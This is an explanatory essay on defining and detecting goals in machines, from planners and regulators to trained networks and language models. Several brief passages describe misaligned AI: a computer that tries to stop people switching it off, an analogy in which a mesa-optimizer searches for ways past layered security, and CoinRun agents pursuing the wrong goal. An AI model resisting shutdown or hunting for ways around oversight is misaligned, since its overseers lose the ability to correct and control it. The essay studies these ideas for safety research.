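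The planner both selects among plans in its world model and controls the factory, where it has one attempt. Suppose it repairs the feeder, but the spare part doesn't fit and the factory makes only 900 paperclips. The planner selected the best plan according to its model but still controlled the factory badly. Demski compares the difference between selection and control to the one between a map and the territory. Chess programs also combine the two, trying out many moves in their calculations to choose each move in the real game, where every move counts. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to build a very powerful controller.

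Demski tried to make the distinction between selection and control exact and didn't succeed. One proposal was that selection works offline, where only the end result matters, while control works online, where every step matters. But evolution is plainly a form of selection, and it looks more like an online process. Demski ended by saying that he was probably still somewhat confused.

### Solving a problem and changing the world

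Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 definition, made a similar distinction in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). In one sense, an optimizer is a program that solves an optimization problem, such as how to divide a limited supply of wire between paperclips and staples to earn the most. In the other sense, it is a system that pushes its surroundings towards some state, as people do.

A program that solves problems like the one about wire is an optimizer only in the first sense. If somebody connected its output to a robot's motors, the robot would move, but there would be no reason to expect it to push the world in any particular direction. Skalse's opposite case is a simple reinforcement learning agent that keeps a table of what it has learned about each situation. It eventually pushes its environment in a consistent direction, but he says it runs no internal optimization algorithm.

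Someone objected that every program runs on a physical computer, so a solver also optimizes its surroundings, beginning with the memory it writes to. Skalse had anticipated this objection by comparing two computers. One solves large problems very quickly, and the other solves problems and also tries to stop people from turning it off while it works. Only the second acts to keep its surroundings in a certain state. The difference doesn't depend on their power, because the first might be the better solver.

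Another reply suggested using "optimizer" for anything that searches, and "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. The program that finds routes on a map is then an optimizer, while the planner is also an agent. This seems the better way to connect search with goals, because searching for the best route doesn't show what the program is trying to do, if anything.

### Working out an answer or learning it

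A machine may also choose well because of earlier searches, without searching now. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, by Beren Millidge, distinguishes direct optimizers, which work out a response when a situation arises, from amortized optimizers, which learn from many solved cases to go straight from a situation to a response. "Amortized" means that the initial computation is spread over later uses.

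Suppose the planner needs ten minutes to choose a plan. An engineer spends 1,000 hours of computing time training a neural network to imitate the planner's past choices, and the network then responds almost instantly. After about 6,000 choices, the network has saved as much computing time as its training took. The *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* reports that such methods are many orders of magnitude faster in some cases.

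While conditions in the factory resemble those in the training examples, the network will repair the feeder on the same mornings as the planner. But if it has only learned to link situations to plans, it contains no predicted yields and no stored goal that the engineer could change to "staples", so the engineer would have to retrain it on new examples. Millidge expects amortized systems to be less prone to sudden changes in ability for a related reason. They depend on how well their training carries over to new situations, whereas a direct optimizer with enough computing time can find a plan unlike anything it has done before.

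Many systems combine search with learned responses. AlphaGo uses trained networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, which makes its search far more efficient. Millidge thinks people combine them too, relying on learned responses when a task is familiar or they aren't concentrating, and planning when a problem is new and they have the energy.

An amortized system could also come to contain a direct optimizer, if searching is the best way to produce the right responses. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when this would pay. Suppose training supplies P bits of optimization, in Yudkowsky's sense, and the system will meet N situations that each need a different policy. It takes f(x) bits of training to produce a system that can do x bits of its own searching in any situation. The rest of the training gets spread over the N situations, so the total for each is

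(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and that providing 20 bits of search in each situation uses up 200 bits of training. With five situations, a system without search gets 200 bits for each, and one with search gets 180. With 100 situations, the system without search gets 10 bits for each, and the one with search gets 28. Search therefore helps when a system has to handle many different situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and it can't show whether any actual network searches.

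### Searching for the letter "A"

Shah's agent that picks actions beginning with the letter "A" is a problem for the 2019 definition because it meets every clause without aiming at anything. It goes through its candidate actions, scores them by their first letter, and could store that scoring rule explicitly.

Suppose the planner always picked the plan whose name comes first alphabetically. It would choose "Buy wire first". If someone renamed that plan "Stock up on wire first", the planner would repair the feeder instead, although neither plan's effects had changed.

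A commenter on *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* replied that a definition only has to rule out scores that depend on how the system represents its candidates, such as their names, and asked whether there was any other kind of counterexample. This repair works if it is stated carefully. The planner's count of paperclips is also a representation, but it changes when the predicted consequences change, not when someone renames a plan. The repair does change the view, though. A machine now counts as goal-directed because it scores its possible actions by their predicted consequences, and searching is only part of that.

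### People who don't store a formula

Shah also argues that a system can have goals without searching for the best action. He writes that many people are goal-directed but don't choose their actions by consulting a goal "baked into the brain". This is a problem for Hubinger and colleagues because their main example of a mesa-optimizer is humans, who were produced by evolution but pursue their own objectives.

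*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) develops the objection. Its author suspects that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when making a decision. Habits and rules of thumb would then largely determine the decision, because they determine which alternatives come up. The author also sees little reason to believe that the brain compares these few alternatives against an explicit objective.

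One reply was that people do sometimes search explicitly, for example when they are trying to get out of debt. The commenter imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk out if she found a door open, but she spends her days reading and socializing. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90% of the time, Carol has about one chance in 100,000 of getting past all of them by luck. Alice and Bob will each look for a way to make all five fail at once, so Bob is nearly as great an escape risk as Alice. Explicit search can therefore matter a great deal even if it is only a small part of what someone does.

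That answers the point about search better than the point about the objective, since Bob can plan an escape without a formula for scoring plans. The commenters disagreed about what "explicit" should mean. One suggested that the connections in the brain might encode an objective function. The post's author replied that information is explicit only if you can extract it easily, and predicted that extracting a coherent objective from a human brain would be very hard.

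If "explicit" means "easy to extract", then whether something is an optimizer depends on how good our instruments are, so the view is no longer independent of the observer. It would be better to require only that something in the system scores the possible actions, and that altering it would alter the choice. The engineer's change from paperclips to staples shows that the planner meets this requirement. Nobody knows how to make such a clean change in a brain, so it is unclear how well people meet it.

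### Networks that follow rules of thumb

The same post describes a small neural network in a maze game with keys and chests. From outside, the network seems to have the goal of getting keys, but it may only be following a rule of thumb of moving along the wall until a key comes into view and then heading for it. As its last step, the network calculates a number for each possible move and makes the move with the highest number.

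Read literally, the 2019 definition might cover even that last step, since the network scores several candidates and selects one. But the rule of thumb doesn't predict where a move will lead, so the network isn't an optimizer under the repaired version of the view. It could still cause trouble by chasing keys where its designers wanted something else. The post therefore recommends worrying about any system that goes badly wrong outside its training, whether or not it searches.

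Mikulik, who also co-wrote the 2019 definition, sympathized. He was happy to drop the claim that "optimizer" is a good description of such agents, but wanted to keep the claim that a trained system's goals generally differ from the reward used in training. More recent work also does not rely on explicit search. In December 2025, a post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained AI motivations in terms of "cognitive patterns", which gain or lose influence over a system's actions through selection.

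Hubinger and colleagues had left open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the kind of optimization they feared, optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define". The network in the maze shows that their definition would be a poor way to identify dangerous systems, but it doesn't show that the network is an optimizer, because a machine can do damage by following a bad rule.

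### What a deterministic program could have done

In the 2019 exchange about paperclips, one commenter said that to "opt" is to choose from a range of possibilities. But the planner's program is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same result. Given predictions of 1,000, 1,500 and 1,800 paperclips, it can only repair the feeder, so it is puzzling to call the other two plans possible.

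Both actions were options in the sense that the program represented them, predicted what each would lead to, and would have chosen either one if its prediction had been the highest. If the planner had predicted 2,000 paperclips from buying wire, it would have bought wire. Russell and Norvig describe a goal-based agent as considering the question "What will happen if I do such-and-such?", whereas a reflex agent's designer has worked out the right action beforehand. Buying wire can be an option in this sense even if the planner could not have bought it with all its predictions unchanged. A planner that sometimes bought wire despite those predictions would make fewer paperclips and would not be more of an optimizer.

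The press's arm can physically move in other directions, but those alternatives exist only in an observer's description of the press. Demski points out that a controller takes exactly one path, so anyone comparing it with other paths must first decide which ones to count. The planner's program already contains a list of alternatives, so nobody has to make that decision for it.

Planners that understand themselves raise a harder puzzle. Flint, drawing on work by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, notes that an agent obeys the same physical laws as its surroundings. If the agent realises this, it may become confused when it considers actions it will not take. Suppose the planner could deduce from its own code that it will repair the feeder. To evaluate buying wire, it would then have to work out what follows from something it knows won't happen. The planner in the factory avoids this because its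 world model takes a plan as given and predicts the results, without modelling where the plan came from. The puzzle is serious for people who want to design machines that reason about themselves, but it gives no reason to deny that this planner compares its plans.

### What the view implies for the three machines

The press is not an optimizer, because it makes its next movement without considering another.

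The regulator isn't an optimizer either, because it calculates one adjustment and makes it without comparing it with others. Someone who finds this definition too strict can follow Demski and call the regulator a controller.

The planner is an optimizer, and its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because it scores its possible actions by how many paperclips it expects from them. It would have that goal even if its world model were poor, like that of Wei Dai's grid robot, or if it made a single plan and then shut down. The lookup table has no goal, nor does a network that has only learned to imitate the planner's choices. The squiggle maximizer has a goal if it chooses its actions by how many squiggles it expects from them, and its makers would have to look inside it to find out whether it does.

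## Whether behaviour can show that a machine has a goal

No test of behaviour could distinguish a planner from a complete lookup table of its responses, but any table someone could build would leave out some situations. An observer can therefore get some evidence of whether a machine plans by putting it in a situation its makers didn't prepare for.

### Two players of tic-tac-toe

*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One computes its move from the position and the rules, using the minimax algorithm. It follows each possible move through every reply to the end of the game, scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and picks the move with the best result against an opponent who plays as well as possible. The other program looks up its move in a table that lists one move for each position. If it is X's turn and X has two squares in the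 top row with the third free, both programs complete the row and win.

Somebody then reverses the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The calculating program now counts completing the row as −1 and avoids it if it can. The table still gives the same move, so the program that reads it completes the row and loses. Shah concludes that the first program looks as if it is trying to win and the second doesn't. He thinks following a list of moves may be too weird and complicated to count as the second program's goal.

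The calculating program passes because it reads the rules as well as the position. Without the new rules, it too would complete the row and lose. A table with a second column for the reversed rules would also pass, so a pass is evidence of calculation only if nobody is likely to have worked out the right responses in advance.

A complete table of moves would be easy to build for tic-tac-toe. The game has 5,478 legal positions, including the empty board and finished games, so a table for both sets of rules needs fewer than 11,000 entries. The computer scientist John Tromp has estimated that chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A machine filling in a billion entries a second would need about 10²⁸ years to complete that table. A program that plays chess well from positions nobody has seen before therefore can't be reading its moves from a complete table. It might still choose them without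 searching, as AlphaGo's policy network does in Go.

One commenter on Shah's post suggested that creating the table, or at least specifying it, took goal-directed behaviour, because somebody had to pick a winning list of moves from all the possible lists. Someone agreed in a reply and added that this goal need not be inside the AI system.

The goal behind a table of tic-tac-toe moves seems to belong to the person who wrote it, who would write a different table if the rules changed. But the goal doesn't always belong to whoever wrote the table. An engineer with no interest in squiggles could record the squiggle maximizer's responses in a table. The table would be full of responses that lead to squiggles, and they would come from the machine the engineer copied.

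### How psychologists tell a goal from a habit

Psychologists have a similar problem with rats. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because it has got into the habit of pressing when it sees the lever.

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for judging whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed. The behaviour must depend on the causal connection between the action and its outcome (the belief criterion) and on whether the animal currently wants that outcome (the desire criterion).

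Chicks running towards food seem to fail the belief criterion. In an experiment that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986, the food bowl moved away twice as fast as a chick approached it, and came closer if the chick walked away. The chicks could only get the food by walking away from it, but they mostly kept chasing it.

Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested the desire criterion in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some of the rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and the rest ill after they ate the free food, so that each rat developed an aversion to one of the foods. When the rats got access to the lever again, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

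The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing it that it now produced something nasty. They had learned separately that the lever brings this food and that this food is disgusting, and they had to combine the two. Illness alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because both had been ill.

In a study published in 1982, Adams trained some rats to press a lever for 100 sugar pellets and others for 500, then gave some of the rats in each group an aversion to the pellets. Rats with the aversion pressed less than rats without it after 100 presses of training, but the aversion made little difference after 500. The usual interpretation is that the extra training had turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

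Before the pellets lost their value, nobody could have told from a single press whether it was an action or a habit. That difference resembles the one between the planner and a network trained to imitate its choices.

### Devaluing paperclips

Someone could run the same kind of test on a paperclip machine. Suppose the machine has two buttons. One starts a line that makes 1,000 steel paperclips a day, and the other starts a line that makes 800 plastic ones. The machine can run only one line at a time. Its makers say it maximizes the number of paperclips in the warehouse at the end of the day. It has pressed the steel button every morning for months.

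The experimenter can't make the machine averse to steel paperclips, but she can make them useless to it. One night she installs a magnetic crane that removes every steel paperclip from the warehouse, in view of the machine's cameras. The next morning she switches off the warehouse counter, so that the machine can't learn from trial and error, and observes which button it presses.

If the planner's world model includes the crane, the planner predicts 0 paperclips in the warehouse from the steel line and 800 from the plastic line, so it presses the plastic button on the first morning. The imitating network presses the steel button, like the rats that had made 500 presses. To test the belief criterion, the experimenter can swap the wires behind the buttons and let the machine see the change. The planner will switch buttons if it can work out what the new wiring does.

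Failing the test doesn't prove that the machine has no goal, because it may just have a poor world model, like Wei Dai's grid robot. Adams and Dickinson addressed a similar problem by later letting the rats earn food again, which confirmed that the aversion was strong enough to reduce their pressing. The experimenter would likewise have to check that the machine had registered the crane.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the machine has a goal either, because an engineer may have foreseen the crane and written a rule for it. The experimenter can reduce this doubt by making many changes that the engineer is unlikely to have thought of, but she can't try them all.

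### Whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turned this kind of experiment into a definition. They count a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. A profit-maximizing firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

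They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, choosing right gives it a chance of only 0.30, so it should choose left and rely on slipping. A mouse that knows about the change and wants the cheese will switch to left, while one that always goes right will not.

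The mouse must be able to learn about the change, for instance by playing many rounds on the new ice. If the experimenter changes the ice in a single round without warning, even the best decision-maker will make the old choice.

Kenton and colleagues also use such experiments to find out what an agent pursues for its own sake. Suppose the planner always orders from the most reliable wire supplier, and we want to know whether its final goal is wire or paperclips. We supply the press with all the wire it can use, so that the planner's orders no longer affect the number of paperclips, and we include this fact in the planner's information. We then make a different supplier the most reliable. If the planner no longer switches, it pursued wire only as a means to something else.

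Next, we give the paperclips away, so that making them no longer earns money. If the planner still adapts whenever the best way of making paperclips changes, it is not making them only for the money.

The test avoids two problems that Kenton and colleagues find in the compression approach of *Agents and Devices*. When a system makes only one choice between left and right, the description of its behaviour is already too short for attributing a goal to shorten it. Compression also uses only what a system actually does, so it might count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

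But the test's result depends on which variables the researcher includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If she leaves paperclips out of her diagram, the method may label wire as the planner's final goal. The proof that the method gives the right answer also assumes that agents always choose optimally, which real machines rarely do. Even with optimal agents, the method can't separate two that share a goal, so it would treat a person and a robot helping that person as one agent.

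*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method can give different answers for what is essentially the same causal model. The method finds an agent only if the researcher includes extra variables for the rules by which things affect each other. The paper also objects to assuming in advance that some variables represent what agents value, and to giving a yes-or-no answer. It proposes a measure of goal-directedness that comes in degrees.

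### When the designer or the training does the adapting

The regulator fails the test. Suppose someone reverses its motor, so that the signal to speed up the wire feed now slows it down. With the earlier correction factor of 0.5, a rate of 94 paperclips a minute falls to 91 and then to 86.5, because each correction increases the error by half. The regulator keeps sending the signal to speed up, and production keeps falling. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room.

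But if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would have designed it differently. So Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent, though the thermostat alone is not. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a different environment would usually have produced a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. They generally don't count the finished policy as one, because it no longer changes.

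Applied to the tic-tac-toe table, this implies, as the commenter said, that the table has a goal only in combination with its writer. It also fits part of the view that a programmed machine only carries out its program. The press doesn't adapt, but the press and its engineer together do, and their goal is the engineer's. Butlin also thought that a system's history matters, but he attributed agency to the trained system itself, not to the system and its training together.

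Including the creation process may hide the goal we are looking for. The agent in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, for example, learned to look for red things. If the doors had been blue, the training would have produced an agent that finds blue doors, so the agent and its training together appear to aim at doors. But people who have to deal with the finished agent will want to know that it looks for red things.

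A finished program can also adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining it. When the experimenter installs the crane, the planner's code stays the same, but its choice changes because it takes in information about the crane and calculates with it. If an engineer has to add the crane to the planner's world model by hand, it is unclear whether she is informing the planner or redesigning it. Whether the planner counts as an agent on its own then depends on where we draw the line between the planner and its engineer.

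### A model inside every good regulator

Tests like these show how a machine responds, but on the comparison view, whether it has a goal depends on how it arrives at the response. Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to connect behaviour to inner workings by proving that a machine can't succeed at certain tasks unless it contains a model of its surroundings.

The best-known attempt is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Their paper's title claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They call a regulator "good" if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure this by entropy, the uncertainty about a result, counted in bits. Entropy is 5 bits if 32 results are equally likely and zero if only one is possible.

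The theorem proves less than its title suggests. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows only that, under several strong assumptions, such a regulator has a deterministic policy, which always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby called that policy a model of the system, but it may give the same response to every state. For example, a controller might cut the power to the factory every morning, whatever is happening inside. The factory then makes zero paperclips every day, so the outcome is perfectly predictable. The controller is therefore a good regulator and, by the same standard, a model of the factory.

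### How much a controller must know

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a more modest claim. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, explains it with a game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 strings of five zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the player enters a string. The computer outputs 00000 if the two match, and otherwise outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

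A player with no information about the secret string does best by entering a fixed string other than 00000, which lowers the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who can see the first digit of the secret string can lower it to 4.85 bits. One who sees all five digits can match the string every time, lowering the entropy to zero.

The post calls a policy blind if its actions don't depend on the starting state. Some blind policies work quite well. Earplugs reduce noise without registering anything about it, whereas noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and play its inverse. The theorem limits how far any policy can outdo the blind ones:

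ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

ΔH is the reduction in entropy that the policy achieves over a single step. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction that any blind policy could achieve with the same dynamics, from any distribution of starting states. I(X; A) is the mutual information between the starting state X and the action A, which is the number of bits of information that each carries about the other. If a machine removes 3 bits of uncertainty and no blind policy could remove more than 1, its actions must carry at least 2 bits of information about the starting state.

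This rules out the controller that always cuts the power, since its actions carry no information about the factory. But the theorem requires much less than a world model. The regulator's adjustments carry information about the current rate of production, even though the regulator doesn't predict anything. According to the post, mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

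Information also doesn't guarantee success. A player could see all five digits and enter a 0 for every 1 and a 1 for every 0. The player's action would then carry all 5 bits of information about the secret string, but the player would do worse than someone who entered 11111 every time.

### Success at many different goals

Richens and colleagues prove that a machine able to pursue many goals must contain a model that predicts what each action will lead to. This result is closer to the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper than their own theorem is.

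The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the machine can observe. The machine can get from any state to any other and always has at least two possible actions, and the environment's probabilities don't change. The machine receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem makes no assumption about how the machine works inside.

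The proof extracts the model by offering the machine choices. Suppose we want to know how likely the press is to start without jamming when the machine pushes a button. We give the machine the goal of pushing the button 100 times and getting either at most r successful starts or more than r, and let it choose which to aim for. If r is 10 and the press usually starts, a competent machine will aim for more than 10. If r is 95, it will aim for at most 95. We raise r by one at a time until the machine switches from aiming for more than r to aiming for at most r. If it switches at 70, the chance of a successful start must be about 70%.

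With a less competent machine, the changeover gives a rougher estimate. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose P is 0.5 and the machine achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, so δ is 0.5. If this holds for goals of up to 101 steps, our estimate will be within 0.1 of the truth. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, it will be within 0.01. So a machine that does reasonably well at long tasks must have a lot of accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails.

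The same isn't true of a machine that only has to achieve things with its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such a machine is perfect at its tasks, nobody can recover the probabilities from its policy, even roughly. The machine only has to pick the action most likely to work, which doesn't require an estimate of how likely that action is to work.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. The environment was much simpler than a factory, but the result suggests that the theorem doesn't depend on unrealistically reliable agents.

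Richens and colleagues left open whether their result holds when the machine can see only part of its environment, as a machine in a real factory would. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to extend the result to that case.

### Why a world model is not yet a goal

In these proofs, "contains a world model" means that someone could work out the model from the machine's policy. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the machine uses the model to plan. Since the theorem depends only on the policy, it also applies to a lookup table that lists the right action for every history and every goal. We could extract the same probabilities from the table, though it never predicts anything. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a machine compares its possible actions, as the comparison view requires.

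The theorem also doesn't show that the machine has a goal of its own, because somebody gives it a new goal for each task. The planner's world model stayed the same when the engineer replaced "paperclips" with "staples". A weather forecasting program also has a world model, but it doesn't try to change the weather.

We usually need to know what a machine predicts to infer its goal from its behaviour. Suppose a machine orders brass wire although steel would yield more paperclips. Its goal may be to make paperclips, and it wrongly predicts that brass will yield more, or its goal may be to have brass. Richens and colleagues note that researchers have methods for working out any one of a machine's goal, its model of the environment and its policy from the other two. Behaviour gives us only the policy, so to work out the goal with these methods we would also need the model.

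We can get better evidence of a goal by changing the environment, as Adams and Dickinson did. If we show the machine that brass wire jams the press and it switches to steel, its goal was probably to make paperclips. Earlier work cited by Richens and colleagues supports this approach. It found that, in general, a researcher can fully determine what a machine is rewarded for only by knowing its best policy in several environments.

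### The agent structure problem

No one has yet proved whether success requires more than a world model. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair, who studies the theory of agents, asks under what conditions a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* treats the Touchette–Lloyd theorem as a small step towards an answer, and says that the problem also covers a representation of what the system values and a planning process.

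Behaviour alone can't show that a machine has a goal, because a big enough lookup table can behave like any planner. The obvious remedy is to limit the system's size. A machine that fits in a warehouse can't store 5 × 10⁴⁴ chess moves, so if it plays well from any position, it must generate its moves in some way that takes less storage.

A system of limited size can succeed at many tasks by searching through possible moves, or by using a trained network that has absorbed the results of earlier searches. Behaviour alone could therefore establish a goal in the comparison view's sense only if someone proved that, past a certain range of tasks, no system of a given size can succeed without comparing actions as it goes. Without that proof, if a machine keeps finding new ways to make paperclips however often we interfere, its behaviour is good evidence that it has a goal in the sense of the prediction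 and disturbance views. The behaviour also makes it likely that something inside the machine is comparing actions, but we would have to look inside to be sure.

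## What studies of trained AI systems have found

We can tell the press, the regulator and the planner apart by reading their programs. A trained neural network is harder to classify, because nobody wrote out its steps or gave it an objective to search with. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that language models learn their own strategies during training, and that their developers can't read those strategies directly. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which of the three machines such a network resembles.

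### AlphaGo and a raw language model

In the 2026 LessWrong discussion, a commenter used the disturbance view to rank AlphaGo above a language model that has had only its initial training on text, because a new prompt can send such a model in a completely different direction.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) similarly describe language models before reinforcement learning as dynamical systems but not optimizers. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes step by step according to a rule, so the billiard ball and the builder both qualify. They add that only a vanishingly small fraction of dynamical systems optimize some fixed quantity, so we shouldn't expect a network to become an optimizer without considerable effort.

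The comparison with AlphaGo is a little unfair, though. AlphaGo's inputs are all Go positions, and its designers built winning into the way it scores them. A prompt can describe a situation, but it can also set the task. Changing a prompt from a request for a poem to a request for a tax calculation is like replacing "paperclips" with "staples" in the planner, as the engineer did. The planner then behaved completely differently, but it was an optimizer both before and after the change. A fairer test would give the model one task and then put obstacles in its way.

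On the comparison view, the two systems differ for another reason. AlphaGo's full program looks ahead through possible moves. The raw model scores every possible next word by estimating how likely it is to come next in a text, and it needn't work out where the word would lead. Finding out whether it sometimes does so anyway requires examining the model's internals.

### The agents that ran past the coin

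*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an early and much-cited experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs through a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

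The paper distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Here the agents kept their skill on the new levels, but they didn't use it to do what they had been rewarded for.

In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate alone doesn't show that it was seeking the coin. When it missed the coin, it kept moving right.

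More varied training changes the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins placed anywhere in it.

These studies assume the prediction view. Two goals fit the training equally well, as with the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, and the researchers kept the one that still predicted the agents' behavior after they moved the coin. This is good evidence that the agents weren't pursuing the coin, but much weaker evidence that they were pursuing the end of the level. The rule "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" predicts the same run, just as "fire at whatever registers as blue" predicted what Alexander's robot did. An experimenter could distinguish this rule from the goal of reaching the end by building levels in which the agent must first go left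 to get there.

### A score for how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses the prediction view to score a system by how much better we can predict its behavior if we assume that it pursues a certain goal than if we guess at random.

The assumption of a goal doesn't yet give a prediction, because a system may pursue its goal well or badly. The method therefore considers every level of success the system could have, and for each level takes the most random policy that achieves it. That policy builds in the goal and the degree of competence and as little else as possible. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best. For a single choice among n actions it is

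MEG = max E[log p(action) − log(1/n)]

where p(action) is the probability that the prediction gave to the action the system took, E is the average over what the system does, and the logarithms are natural ones. For a series of choices, the terms add up.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it will move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which scores

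0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always turns left, which behaves like the press, also correctly scores 0, because it finds the cheese only half the time.

Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The paper allows this score because the measure captures how unlikely it is that the mouse's record is an accident, but suggests adding a minus sign for anyone who finds the score unnatural.

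The paper also applies the measure to policies for a grid of 40 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. With one goal square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the environment's actual reward. With four goal squares, it scored only 18.9. Many more policies do well when the task is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at anything.

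When a program searched for the best-fitting goal itself, the score stayed between 32 and 36 however many goal squares there were. The best policy always headed for the nearest ones, so a narrower goal than the official one described it better. An observer who inferred the goal from the behaviour would have concluded that the agent cared only about those squares, and nothing in the behaviour shows that conclusion to be wrong.

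These were small demonstrations, and the method is hard to apply to larger systems. The calculation may become intractable, and the researcher must be able to run different policies in the system's environment. The choice of variables matters even more. With one of Shah's trivial utility functions, any policy that always gives the same response is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so we would learn very little from scoring a language model by the text it produces. We would have to name something outside the text that the model might be trying to affect.

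The score also applies only to the situations where it was measured. CoinRun agents measured during training, for example, would score well on the goal of reaching the coin. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that changing the environment, as in *Discovering Agents*, might separate true goals from ones that only fit the training conditions.

### Whether language models use the abilities they have

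A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second of these alone. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

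A model scores 1 if it does the task as well as its abilities allow, even if the result is poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. Two blocks picked at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres. Suppose a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 16.5 centimetres, but its towers average 16.2. Its score is its actual gain over random picking, 1.2 centimetres, divided by the 1.5 centimetres it could have gained, which is 0.8.

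To find out how well a model could do the tower task given its abilities, Everitt and colleagues first asked it only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the task, adding similar errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and then build them. While it was building, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the work.

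They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results were consistent with both being fully goal-directed. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built a poor tower without doing so.

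The length of the conversation didn't fully explain why the models fell short of their abilities. When researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse, but encouragement didn't bring its performance close to what its abilities allowed.

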